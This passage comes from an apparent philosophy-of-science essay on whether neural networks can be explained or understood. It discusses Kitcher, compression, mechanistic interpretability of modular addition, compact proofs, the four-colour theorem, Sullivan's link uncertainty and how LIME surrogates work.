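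Prasetya is therefore right that the indefeasibility thesis fails on Kitcher's theory, though not because of length. Complexity is harmless if it contributes to the conclusion. Kitcher discusses somebody who explains why the salt dissolves by saying that it is "hexable", which is true of everything. The conclusion follows without that word, so by a principle of simplification we should drop it. Similarly, if the absolute-value network has a third hidden unit whose outgoing weight is 0, we can derive the output without calculating that unit's activation, and the shorter derivation should replace one that includes this step.

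Erasmus and Brunet also reply that AI research has its own unifying patterns. Researchers use gradient descent to analyse many systems, a ResNet-18 can sort images into more than 1,000 categories, and people can approximate many networks with decision trees. The first two are good examples, but they mostly unify facts about training and design, and do not explain why a particular mammogram received a particular grade. The decision trees fit Kitcher's theory less well, because applying one method repeatedly is not the same as repeating one pattern of argument, and a tree that only approximates a network does not entail the network's output.

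David Lewis raised a more basic problem for Kitcher, which is that the world might not be unified. A network might memorise half its answers and calculate the other half by a rule that would also have given the memorised answers. The most unified account of its outputs would be that it always follows the rule, and that account would be false. A researcher could show this by damaging the part that applies the rule and finding that half the answers survive. Kitcher could reply that the results of such experiments also belong to K, so the best system of beliefs has to cover them. This reply saves the theory, but it means the theory can't identify the right explanation until the causal evidence is in.

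Kitcher's theory is awkward for both sides because the pattern that most easily unifies networks, "multiply, add and apply the activation function", is also the explanation that people find useless. They want a short account of a particular network.

### Explanation as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect explanation with compression in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On this view, we understand a series of observations if we have something shorter that lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. A pendulum's positions over an hour would fill many pages, but we can recover them all from an equation and the starting conditions. A random series has no such summary, and some functions have no description much shorter than a list of their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone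 is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but may be no easier to understand.

The absolute-value network has only four weights, so there is little to compress. Compression is more useful for a larger version with one input, 1,000 ReLU hidden units and one output, which has 2,000 weights. When the input x is positive, only the units with positive incoming weights are active. The output is then P × x, where P is the sum of each active unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. When x is negative, only the units with negative incoming weights are active, and the output is N × x, where N is the same sum over those units. If P = 1 and N = −1, the network computes the absolute value. The two sums, or the words "it computes the absolute value", then describe the output as accurately as all 2,000 weights do.

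Kitcher gives a comparable example from biology, in which a city's hospitals record about 1.04 boys born for every girl over a century. A complete causal history of every conception and pregnancy exists, but nobody wants it as an explanation. Biologists explain the ratio by pointing out that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers at reproductive age and that more boys than girls die before reaching it.

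But "it computes the absolute value" leaves out how the network computes it. The original network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Another could pass the input straight to the output unit and compute 2 × ReLU(x) − x. For x = −3, the second network gives 0 + 3 = 3, and for x = 5 it gives 10 − 5 = 5. The short description fits both networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations at each layer.

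By that definition, however, the complete list of weights is faithful, since it reproduces every activation exactly. Brevity therefore has to be a separate requirement. It depends partly on our vocabulary, since the absolute value function is quick to describe only because mathematicians have a name for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the right compressions are those that help people understand. Someone who thinks an explanation can exist without anybody understanding it will hold that brevity makes an explanation better but isn't required for it to be one.

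### Networks that add around a clock

Researchers have found such compressed accounts for small networks that do modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised these sums and failed on the rest. Much later, it suddenly began to get the rest right.

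They found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by turning. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, the position of 2. The network represents a position by its sine and cosine and adds angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

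where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for each step. It then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the answers next to it. On the clock face, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees, separates them, because 2 scores 1 again but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Across both circles, 2 totals 2 and no other answer totals more than 1. Nanda's network used five circles. Removing the corresponding waves from its calculations ruined its performance, while removing everything else did no harm. One formula and five step sizes therefore account for most of what the network's more than 200,000 weights do.

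The account also explains why the network suddenly improved on new sums during training. The circles had begun to form gradually long before, and the improvement came when training had removed most of the memorised answers.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some of these networks seemed to average the two positions instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of a straight line from 9 to 5 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and doubling that also gives 2. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock. Modulo 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. Small changes in a network's design or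 starting weights could determine which method it learned, and some networks used both at once.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are variants of one algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so the two remainders together identify it. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each circle still narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie near each other on that circle, and several circles together leave only one candidate. The theory predicts that the number of circles a deep network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments confirmed this.

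This is unification much as Kitcher describes it, with one pattern and different fillings. The prediction matters because it could have turned out wrong, whereas an abstract enough description would fit almost any network that adds correctly. We still need the earlier distinction to explain why a particular network is less confident about a particular sum. A network that averages positions gets a weak signal from numbers at nearly opposite positions, whereas one that adds the angles need not.

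### Measuring an explanation by a proof

Judging explanations by compression requires a test that rules out short but inaccurate descriptions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn explanations of a network into mathematical proofs about its accuracy, then measure each proof's length and how much accuracy it guarantees.

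Suppose we want to prove that the absolute-value network gives the right answer for every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. Without an explanation, we can run all 2,001 inputs. If we know that one hidden unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones, the proof needs only two cases. A false explanation, for example that both units respond to positive numbers, would not give us a proof.

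Gross and colleagues applied this to small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The networks give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Proofs that use this fact don't have to check every list, so the work can grow with 64³, about 262,000, instead of 64⁴. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starting weights. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding led to better guarantees.

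The shortest proofs, however, guaranteed less accuracy. Real weights contain small irregularities that fit no description. A proof that doesn't examine each one must allow for all of them pushing the output toward a wrong answer, and these allowances add up from one step to the next. The network may therefore be right almost always even though the short proof can't show it.

Proofs of this kind have also exposed gaps in earlier explanations. Researchers knew what went into the layer of ReLU units in the modular addition networks and what came out, but they could check the layer only by running it on input after input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, showed that in networks that average positions, the layer approximates a known trigonometric integral the way students estimate the area under a curve, by adding up thin rectangles. Each unit contributes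 one rectangle. This let them put a limit on the layer's error without trying every input.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, applied the same test to two conflicting published accounts of networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Neither account led to a useful guarantee of the networks' accuracy. A new account that incorporated parts of both gave a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every case, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55 per cent, so the new account was still incomplete or did not fit all the networks.

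A compact proof measures only explanations of why a network is accurate over all its inputs. It adds little to our understanding of a single output, since running the network once already proves what that output is. It also requires a mathematical definition of the right answer. Addition has one, but the correct grade for a mammogram depends on what radiologists would say, which nobody can write into a proof.

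### What would a general theory unify?

The networks that do addition are tiny, and each account covers one task. Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning in general, and they want it to have the scope of physics. They call it "learning mechanics" because it would describe how a network's weights change during training, much as mechanics describes how bodies move under forces.

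Some regularities of the required kind already exist. If researchers double both the step size and the number of examples in each batch, and halve the number of steps, training often follows nearly the same course. With the right scaling of weights and step sizes, the best step size for a narrow network is also close to the best for a much wider one, so developers can tune a small model, which costs less to train, and transfer the setting to a large one. Image generators with different architectures can also produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

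The error of large models also falls in a regular way as they grow, roughly in proportion to

N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights and α is a constant. If α were 0.1, a network ten times as large would have about 21 per cent less error. Researchers can measure α, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict it in advance for realistic networks. They list this among the problems that they expect a theory to solve in the next decade.

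Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is more sceptical about how far such regularities reach. Nguyen contrasts gravity, which both pulls a stone to the ground and keeps the moon in orbit, with predictions about deep learning, which typically hold only in closely related settings. Nguyen adds that successful results usually come from exploration rather than from testing predictions. The transfer of step sizes is a partial counterexample, since it began as a theoretical prediction and worked in practice. But it carries over from one network to a wider network of the same design, which is a much narrower range than gravity covers. The mathematics behind it also concerns networks of unlimited width, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully account for how well the method works at ordinary widths.

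If learning mechanics succeeds, it will mainly answer questions about training: why it works at all, why different networks end up with similar internal representations, and how performance depends on size and data. It might also justify claims that mechanistic interpretability researchers now take for granted, such as the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. That would help with the dispute over whether to allow only linear transformations when matching an algorithm to a network.

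Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to explain averages and other summary quantities, but not everything a network does. They compare a theory that described every detail to a map as large as the world. They leave the meaning of particular features and circuits to mechanistic interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning. An astronomer cannot work out where Mars is tonight from Newton's laws alone, without an observation of where it was before. Similarly, someone who wanted to know why a network graded one woman's mammogram "extremely dense" would still have to look inside that network.

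## Can there be an explanation that nobody understands?

Suppose researchers look inside the breast-density network and find no short account of how it grades mammograms. They can still calculate a grade from the pixels, but the calculation takes millions of correct steps, with no pattern that a person could take in. Does the grade have no explanation, or does it have one that nobody understands? More research on the network would not settle this, because two people could agree about every weight and still give different answers if they disagreed about how explanation relates to understanding.

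People often say that explanation and understanding go together. They may mean either that anyone who understands why something happens must have an explanation of it, or that nothing counts as an explanation unless it could make somebody understand.

The claim that understanding requires an explanation does not imply that an explanation requires understanding, nor does the second claim imply the first. Someone who accepts only the first can believe in explanations a billion lines long that nobody will ever grasp. Someone who accepts only the second can believe that a mechanic understands an engine by feel and has no explanation to give. The limits of human understanding support the strongest version of the black-box thesis, that no explanation exists, only if the second claim is true.

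### Feeling, grasping and using

Hempel kept understanding out of his theory of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this was partly because people in his day thought of understanding as a subjective feeling, often one of familiarity. That feeling is a poor guide to whether something has been explained. Everybody is familiar with things falling to the ground, but this does not explain why they fall.

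Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, observes that scientists and laypeople alike take the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is good, but holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Eighteenth-century chemists who explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, presumably felt that they understood burning. Henk de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, took Trout to be dismissing understanding as irrelevant to science. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had overlooked the difference between genuine and counterfeit understanding. A doctor's bafflement at a neural network is therefore no evidence that its outputs lack an explanation, and a doctor who feels satisfied with an explanation may have accepted a bad one.

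Other philosophers, including Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, describe understanding as a grasp of explanations. For Strevens, understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct scientific explanation of it. Khalifa compares the grasp to scientific knowledge. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019), he even thinks that a theory of how scientists come to know explanations leaves nothing important to add about scientific understanding. Both accept that there is no understanding without explanation, but they can still allow for explanations that nobody understands, just as archaeologists have texts that nobody can read.

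De Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to people who can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Likewise, someone who knows that one unit of the absolute-value network handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones can see that raising the input from −4 to −3 will lower the output. Nobody can see how a network will behave in this way from a list of its 11 million weights.

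What scientists find intelligible also changes over time. Páez quotes de Regt's example of gravity. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers thought that only pushes and pulls by direct contact were intelligible. After Newton's success, those of the eighteenth century treated gravity, which acts at a distance, as a model of intelligibility. If de Regt is right, an account of a network that makes no sense to anyone now may one day be intelligible.

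Peter Lipton denied that understanding always requires an explanation. One of his examples is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. It can show somebody that Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky because the earth is overtaking it, even if that person couldn't put the reason into words. People also learn how a machine works by adjusting a lever and watching what else moves. Strevens or Khalifa could reply that someone who has watched the orrery has a nonverbal explanation. That seems fair, because if a diagram can be an explanatory text, a moving model probably can too. The lever is a better example for Lipton, since someone who learned by tinkering may have nothing to show anybody else.

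### Explanations for an audience

Pragmatic theories make explanation depend on the people who ask for it or receive it. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and which answers are relevant depends on the context of the question. One of his stories reverses the flagpole example. A man builds a tower just tall enough for its evening shadow to reach a certain terrace, so the shadow is part of the answer to why the tower is that tall.

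The question "Why did the network grade this mammogram as extremely dense?" can also mean different things. A radiologist might want to know why the network did not choose the grade below, while a patient might want to know why her mammogram got a higher grade than last year's. A good answer to one question may not answer the other.

But van Fraassen's theory does not by itself rule out an explanation that nobody understands. An answer can be true, relevant to the question and far too long for the questioner to follow. Peter Achinstein's theory comes closer to ruling it out, because it treats explaining as something a person does with words, intending to make something understandable. A researcher who hands over 11 million weights, knowing that nobody could follow them, is not explaining anything in this sense. But Achinstein requires the intention rather than success, so a lecturer who tries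 to make the tides understandable and fails has still been explaining them.

Páez objects that pragmatic theories of this kind lack objectivity. If an explanation were whatever satisfied its audience, phlogiston would have explained burning. Requiring an explanation to be both true and understandable avoids this problem, and that is the position that matters for neural networks.

### Explainable but not understandable

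Erasmus and colleagues argue that large networks are explainable but often not understandable. They base the claim of explainability on their indefeasibility thesis, which implies that size alone never makes a network unexplainable.

Erasmus and colleagues then turn to theories of understanding. They find that these theories, though different, require a person who understands to have an explanation and to meet some further condition, such as grasping it. Meeting that condition depends partly on a person's abilities and background, so an engineer may understand an explanation of a network when a radiologist does not. An explanation can therefore exist even if its complexity prevents someone from understanding it.

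They recommend dealing with this through "interpretation", their term for turning one explanation into another that people understand better. One way is to explain less. If we only want to explain the absolute-value network's outputs for positive inputs, we can replace y = |x| with the simpler y = x.

Erasmus and colleagues anticipate the pragmatist objection that something nobody understands is not an explanation. They reply that understanding requires explanation, but that it would be a mistake to infer from this that we cannot explain what we do not understand. They are right about the inference, but pragmatists can hold that explanation requires understanding without relying on it, and the failure of one argument for that claim does not make the claim false.

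Erasmus and colleagues add that people can explain things they do not understand, which is surely part of learning. A student may be able to recite the explanation of the tides long before she understands it, though her teacher already does. The example refutes the claim that everyone who gives an explanation must understand it, but leaves open whether there are explanations that nobody could understand.

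The view that explanation requires understanding is also consistent with the fact that understanding varies from person to person. Peanuts are food even though some people cannot eat them, but gravel is not food, because nobody can digest it. Someone who holds this view can likewise say that a derivation with 11 million premises is not an explanation, because nobody can understand it.

Their remaining replies are about convenience. People can choose whichever kind of explanation suits their purpose without making the purpose part of the definition. The traditional theories share a structure that is useful for defining interpretation, and keeping "explanation" and "understanding" apart makes it clear that complexity threatens understanding rather than explanation. These are sensible reasons for adopting a vocabulary, but they will not persuade anyone who thinks the vocabulary leaves out the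 point of explaining things.

There is a better argument that explanation doesn't require understanding. The flagpole and the hexed salt count against Hempel because the first gets the causal direction wrong and the second cites an irrelevant fact, not because people fail to understand them. Anyone who wants to require understanding therefore needs a different counterexample, one that cites the right causes and still fails to explain. The obvious candidate is a derivation too long for anyone to follow, but the two sides already disagree about whether such a derivation explains.

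Requiring understanding also has an awkward consequence. If the longest derivation anybody could understand had 10,000 steps, one with 10,001 would explain nothing, even if the extra step were trivial. This objection is not decisive, since "climbable" has no sharp boundary either, and some cliffs are plainly not climbable. But it does suggest that whether a derivation counts as an explanation would depend as much on people's abilities as on the derivation itself.

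### Giving up explanation

Erasmus and colleagues keep explanation and accept that people may not understand it, whereas Páez proposes that researchers stop seeking true explanations of opaque networks and aim for understanding instead. He thinks such explanations are out of reach, for reasons involving laws and unverifiable weights.

Páez holds that people show they understand something by successfully using what they know. He follows Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, for whom understanding is the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a desired change. He also counts the ability to repair, profit from or game a system as a sign of understanding. Knowing a cause is not enough for understanding. A student who has learned that carbon dioxide causes global warming can correctly answer "Why is the earth warming?", but if she has no idea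 how carbon dioxide traps heat, she cannot say what would happen if emissions stopped.

An advantage of this view is that researchers can test for understanding instead of asking people how they feel. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which people received advice from an automated system along with different kinds of explanation. The researchers tested whether participants could identify the factor that had decided the advice, and whether they could predict the advice in new situations. Participants who saw only statements of how the advice would have differed in other circumstances did no better on either test than those who saw no explanation. Participants who saw the system's rules were better at identifying the decisive factor but no better at predicting new advice. By Páez's standard, neither kind of explanation gave people much understanding of what the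 system would do next.

Success also depends on who is using the network and for what. Páez points out that a doctor or a parole officer is not supposed to become a computer scientist. He agrees with Miller and colleagues that AI researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users, which Miller's group compares to "the inmates running the asylum".

It is less clear how much success is enough. A radiologist might learn from experience that the breast-density network is unreliable on blurred images, and use it well, without knowing anything about how it works. Páez seems ambivalent about such cases. He calls tinkering with a system an obvious way to begin to understand it, but he says that people who only change a network's inputs and watch its outputs are not really reasoning about what would happen if things were different. To do that, he thinks, they need some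 knowledge of how the model works as a whole. He expects them to get it from simplified models that are not strictly true, so he has to argue that false accounts can give understanding.

Understanding in Páez's sense also probably still involves explanation. Someone who can say how and why the output would change if an activation were different has an explanation, in Woodward's sense, of at least part of the network's behaviour. If Páez adopted Woodward's theory, he could say that people who understand a network in his sense can often explain it too.

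### What the two claims imply

It is an empirical question whether there are networks whose workings no person could ever follow, even with years of study. But supposing that there is one makes it easier to see what each combination of the two claims implies.

| No understanding without explanation | No explanation without understanding | What follows for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | It can have an explanation, but no person understands its working. |
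| Accept | Accept | It has no explanation, and no person understands its working. |
| Reject | Accept | It has no explanation, but people may understand something about it in other ways, such as by tinkering. |
| Reject | Reject | It can have an explanation that nobody follows, and people may understand something about it in other ways. |

The strongest version of the black-box thesis is true of this network if we accept "no explanation without understanding". If we reject that claim, the network could still lack an explanation for another reason, for example because its weights don't meet Hempel's requirements. The other claim affects only whether people can understand the network without an explanation.

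The view of Erasmus and colleagues belongs in the first row of the table. Páez reaches the verdict in the third row, but for a different reason. He denies that people can state and check a true explanation of an opaque network, whereas the table is about whether they could understand one.

The second and third rows also rest on the assumption that the "somebody" who has to understand an explanation is human. If an explanation only has to be understandable to some possible mind, a network that no person can follow may still have an explanation.

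### Whose understanding counts?

Laypeople's understanding would be a poor test of whether something has an explanation. Most laypeople cannot follow the physics of semiconductors, but nobody concludes that transistors have no explanation. A hospital that owes a patient an explanation of her diagnosis must give her one she can understand, but that requirement comes from the hospital's duty to her and does not apply to explanations in general.

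Experts are a more reasonable standard, but it is hard to define how much they can understand. An expert with pencil and paper can follow longer arguments than one without, and a team can follow even longer ones. Each engineer on a large computer system may understand one part and rely on colleagues for the rest. If no single person understands the whole system, we have to decide whether the team does. Denying that it does would imply that much of modern technology is understood by no one.

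The hardest cases are those in which experts rely on machines. Mathematicians have argued for decades about one such case, the proof of the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier published a version in which a proof-checking program verified every step.

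The strategy of the proof is not hard to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Mathematicians listed 633 arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest. So no map needs five colours. But checking the arrangements takes an enormous number of steps, and nobody has gone through them all by hand.

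The proof that six colours are enough, by contrast, starts from the fact that every flat map has a region with at most five neighbours. We set that region aside and colour the rest of the map in the same way. Its neighbours then use at most five colours, so a sixth is free when we put it back. Anyone who has followed this proof can use it to answer new questions. On the surface of a doughnut, for example, every map has a region with at most six neighbours, so the same argument shows that seven colours are enough.

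Erasmus and colleagues mention Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem as a deduction too long to hold in mind, and suggest looking in such cases for a shorter deduction from the same premises to the same conclusion. On their view, the long proof can already be part of an explanation. Mathematicians accept that it establishes the theorem, but this shows only that a proof can be valid when nobody can follow all of it. Many people who know both this proof and the proof of the six-colour theorem would say that they understand why six colours are enough but only know *that* four are. The example therefore gives some support to the view that explanation requires understanding.

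The four-colour proof also shows that understanding can be partial. People understand its strategy and leave the checking of cases to a computer. They might come to understand a large network in the same way, by grasping what its main parts do and leaving the remaining details to a computer.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people cannot survey the steps a computer carries out in a computer-assisted proof, and Paul Teller replied that they can, with the computer's help. In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart (2025) considers a similar reply for scientists who use neural networks. If understanding requires answering what-if questions, a scientist can change the input, run the network and read off the answer. Beisbart doubts that this is enough for the scientist to understand, because strictly speaking the scientist and the computer would understand only together, and people usually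 want to know what human beings understand on their own.

But pencil and paper are aids too, so the use of a tool cannot be the whole problem. What the researcher understands without the tool matters more. If a researcher learns from an AI system that a network adds numbers by representing them as rotations around a circle, she understands the network as well as if a colleague had made the discovery. If the system only answers individual questions about what the network would do, she will need it again for the next question.

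Finally, a machine might understand networks that no human can, as Lillicrap and Kording's superhuman AI could. If a machine's understanding counts, it would satisfy "no explanation without understanding", and the strongest version of the black-box thesis would fail for any network that such a machine could understand. The limits of the human mind might still keep us from explaining the network to ourselves.

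However, successful prediction does not by itself show that a machine understands. An exact copy of the breast-density network would predict the grade the original gives to any image, but it would be odd to say that the copy understands the original. The copy fails De Regt's condition because it reaches its predictions only by doing the exact calculation. A machine that understood the network would need to recognise at least some consequences without going through all the steps. If no shortcut exists, even a superhuman machine could not do this.

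### Understanding the world through an opaque network

Scientists often use a neural network only as a means to understand something else, such as the weather or a disease. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can do this even if they don't understand the network itself. She claims that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

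Sullivan begins with Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Two kinds of coins are placed on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square, and this continues until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when only 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind.

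The result is the same whether a person moves the coins or a computer runs the model, and nobody needs to know where a particular coin went. Sullivan concludes that not knowing how a model carries out its task need not prevent understanding. But the model alone shows only how segregation could arise. To learn whether it explains segregation in real cities, researchers had to find out whether people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they move. Studies in the early 1990s provided limited evidence that they do.

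She then compares three networks that are, in her view, equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles and skin lesions as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is a good guide to melanoma, so link uncertainty is low.
- Deep Patient, which learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people, predicts which of 78 diseases a patient will develop. It did unexpectedly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspect that this is because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test says little about who is ill. The network may partly track doctors' decisions instead of the causes of disease, and link uncertainty is higher.
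- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Shown five pictures of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time. For women the figure was 83 per cent. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Link uncertainty is very high.

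Sullivan reasons that because opacity is the same in all three cases, the differences in how much we understand must come from the link. This is good evidence that the link matters, but not that opacity is irrelevant. To test whether opacity matters too, we would have to compare networks whose links to the world are equally strong but which differ in how well people understand the networks themselves.

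Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make this objection in a reply to Sullivan, and add that networks are not much like Schelling's model. People can know the rule that all the coins in the model obey without having followed any of them. But nobody chose the rule that a trained network follows, and it may be too complicated to state. Räz and Beisbart also deny that link uncertainty and opacity are independent, and Sullivan's third example supports them. Part of the reason for doubting that the network reveals anything about hormones is that it responds to grooming, which is a fact about how the network works.

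Much of the disagreement is about the kind of understanding at stake. Räz and Beisbart accept that opaque networks can improve people's understanding of a subject in a broad sense, by suggesting hypotheses and revealing connections. But they deny that a network lets people understand why a particular thing happens when they do not know how the network arrives at its answer. Deep Patient may correctly predict that a man will develop schizophrenia, but his doctor will not learn from the prediction why he does.

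Beisbart's 2025 paper sets out what this kind of understanding would require. One of its examples is a group of 32 networks that learned to forecast the weather from past data, with almost no scientific knowledge built in, and did only slightly worse than a leading conventional model. Suppose one such network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart draws on several theories of understanding and concludes that a scientist understands why the storm occurs only if five conditions hold:

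- the scientist has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm and also, for instance, contains a law or describes a cause, without irrelevant information;
- the explanation is correct, at least in its central points;
- the scientist accepts it;
- the scientist can reason with it, for example about what would happen under slightly different conditions;
- the scientist has good reason to accept it.

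The network does supply a kind of argument: yesterday's temperatures and pressures had certain values, tomorrow's weather depends on them in the way the network calculates, and so there will be a storm. But without knowing more about the network, nobody can tell whether its calculation contains a law of nature or only exploits a correlation. In a conventional weather simulation, programmers put in the laws of fluid flow, so they know the laws are there even if they cannot follow the calculation.

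For Beisbart, then, a network might contain an explanation of the storm that no one has yet found. A long record of accurate forecasts, for example, could give the scientist good reason to believe this. But the scientist still wouldn't have the explanation, just as I can trust that my friend knows where the party is without knowing where it is myself. The scientist also couldn't use the explanation to reason about other storms.

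Researchers have sometimes extracted a law from a trained network. Lemos and colleagues, for example, trained one on the movements of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network and designed it so that some of its quantities represented forces between pairs of bodies.

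People can also learn about causes without looking inside a model, by running it with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger studied a model of the earth's temperature, a collection of decision trees trained on past data. They ran it with and without the effects of human greenhouse gas emissions, and it reproduced the observed warming only when they included those effects. If the model tracks the climate accurately, this is evidence that people have caused at least part of the warming. Beisbart agrees that scientists could use a neural network in the same way.

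This supports Sullivan up to a point, since the researchers did not need to follow the model's inner workings. But they did need to know a good deal about the climate. If some unmeasured cause of warming had increased along with emissions, the model could have attributed that warming to emissions. The comparison also does not show how greenhouse gases warm the air, which scientists know from physics.

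## Do simplified models and a network's own words explain what it does?

A radiologist who can't follow 11 million weights might settle for a simpler model that gives nearly the same grades. If the network were a language model, she could also ask it why it gave its answer. Either explanation would be short enough to read, but the simpler model may work quite differently from the network, and the language model may describe a method it never used.

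### Turning one explanation into another

Replacing the weights with a simpler, more understandable model is an example of what Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation. A total interpretation changes every part of an explanation, including the fact being explained. Suppose an explanation says that a variable v affects how a network grades breast tissue, and researchers discover that v measures how much white tissue the mammogram shows. If they replace v throughout, the new explanation is of a different fact, that white tissue affects the grade. A partial interpretation changes only some parts of the explanation. For example, a shorter proof of the four-colour theorem would change only the steps between the premises and the conclusion.

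An interpretation can also be local, meaning it explains only some of what the original explained. For example, Newton's law of gravitation accounts for the pull between any two planets, while a version restricted to the earth accounts only for the pull between the earth and other bodies.

Finally, the new explanation may be exactly equivalent to the old one (isomorphic) or only approximate it. The rule "if x is negative, return −x; otherwise return x" is exactly equivalent to the absolute-value network and easier to read. To find an approximation, researchers look for a function g whose outputs stay close to those of the network's function f, for example by making the total squared difference small:

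∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

Decision trees can approximate a network to any desired accuracy, but trees that approximate useful networks tend to be very large, and the one for the folding network would be too.

This account has a problem if g only approximates f, because the premise "the network computes g" is then false, and a DN explanation needs true premises. Páez's complaint about factivity therefore has some force here, although it had little against the list of weights.

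Stating how large the error can be would solve the problem. Suppose a network classifies a mammogram as dense if its score is above 4. A simple model gives the mammogram a score of 9, and on images like this one it never differs from the network by more than 2. The network's score is then at least 7, so it classifies the mammogram as dense. Every premise is true and the conclusion follows, even though the simple model gets the score wrong. But people who fit simple models to networks seldom have such a guarantee.

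### How LIME and SHAP work

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate a network's outputs, either for all inputs or only for those near a particular input. The second kind is called local, and the best-known method for building one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) describes how it works. To explain why a network rejected a loan application, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different income in one and a different debt in another. It runs the network on each copy, then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For a photograph, it makes the copies by greying out different patches.

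In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. The network's output for a copy is f(z), the weight π(z) is larger the closer the copy is to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features that g uses.

For the absolute-value network at x = −3, we might try the inputs −3.5, −3 and −2.5. The outputs are 3.5, 3 and 2.5, and the line g(x) = −x fits them exactly. It is also right for every other negative input. But at x = 3 the line gives −3 instead of 3, and it slopes downward where the network's output rises.

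The line also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. If we try −5, −3, −1 and 1 and give them equal weight, the outputs are 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the best line is g(x) = 1.1 − 0.7x. At x = −3, the input we wanted to explain, this line gives 3.2 instead of 3. If we spread the inputs evenly from −10 to 10, the best line is flat, as though the input made no difference.

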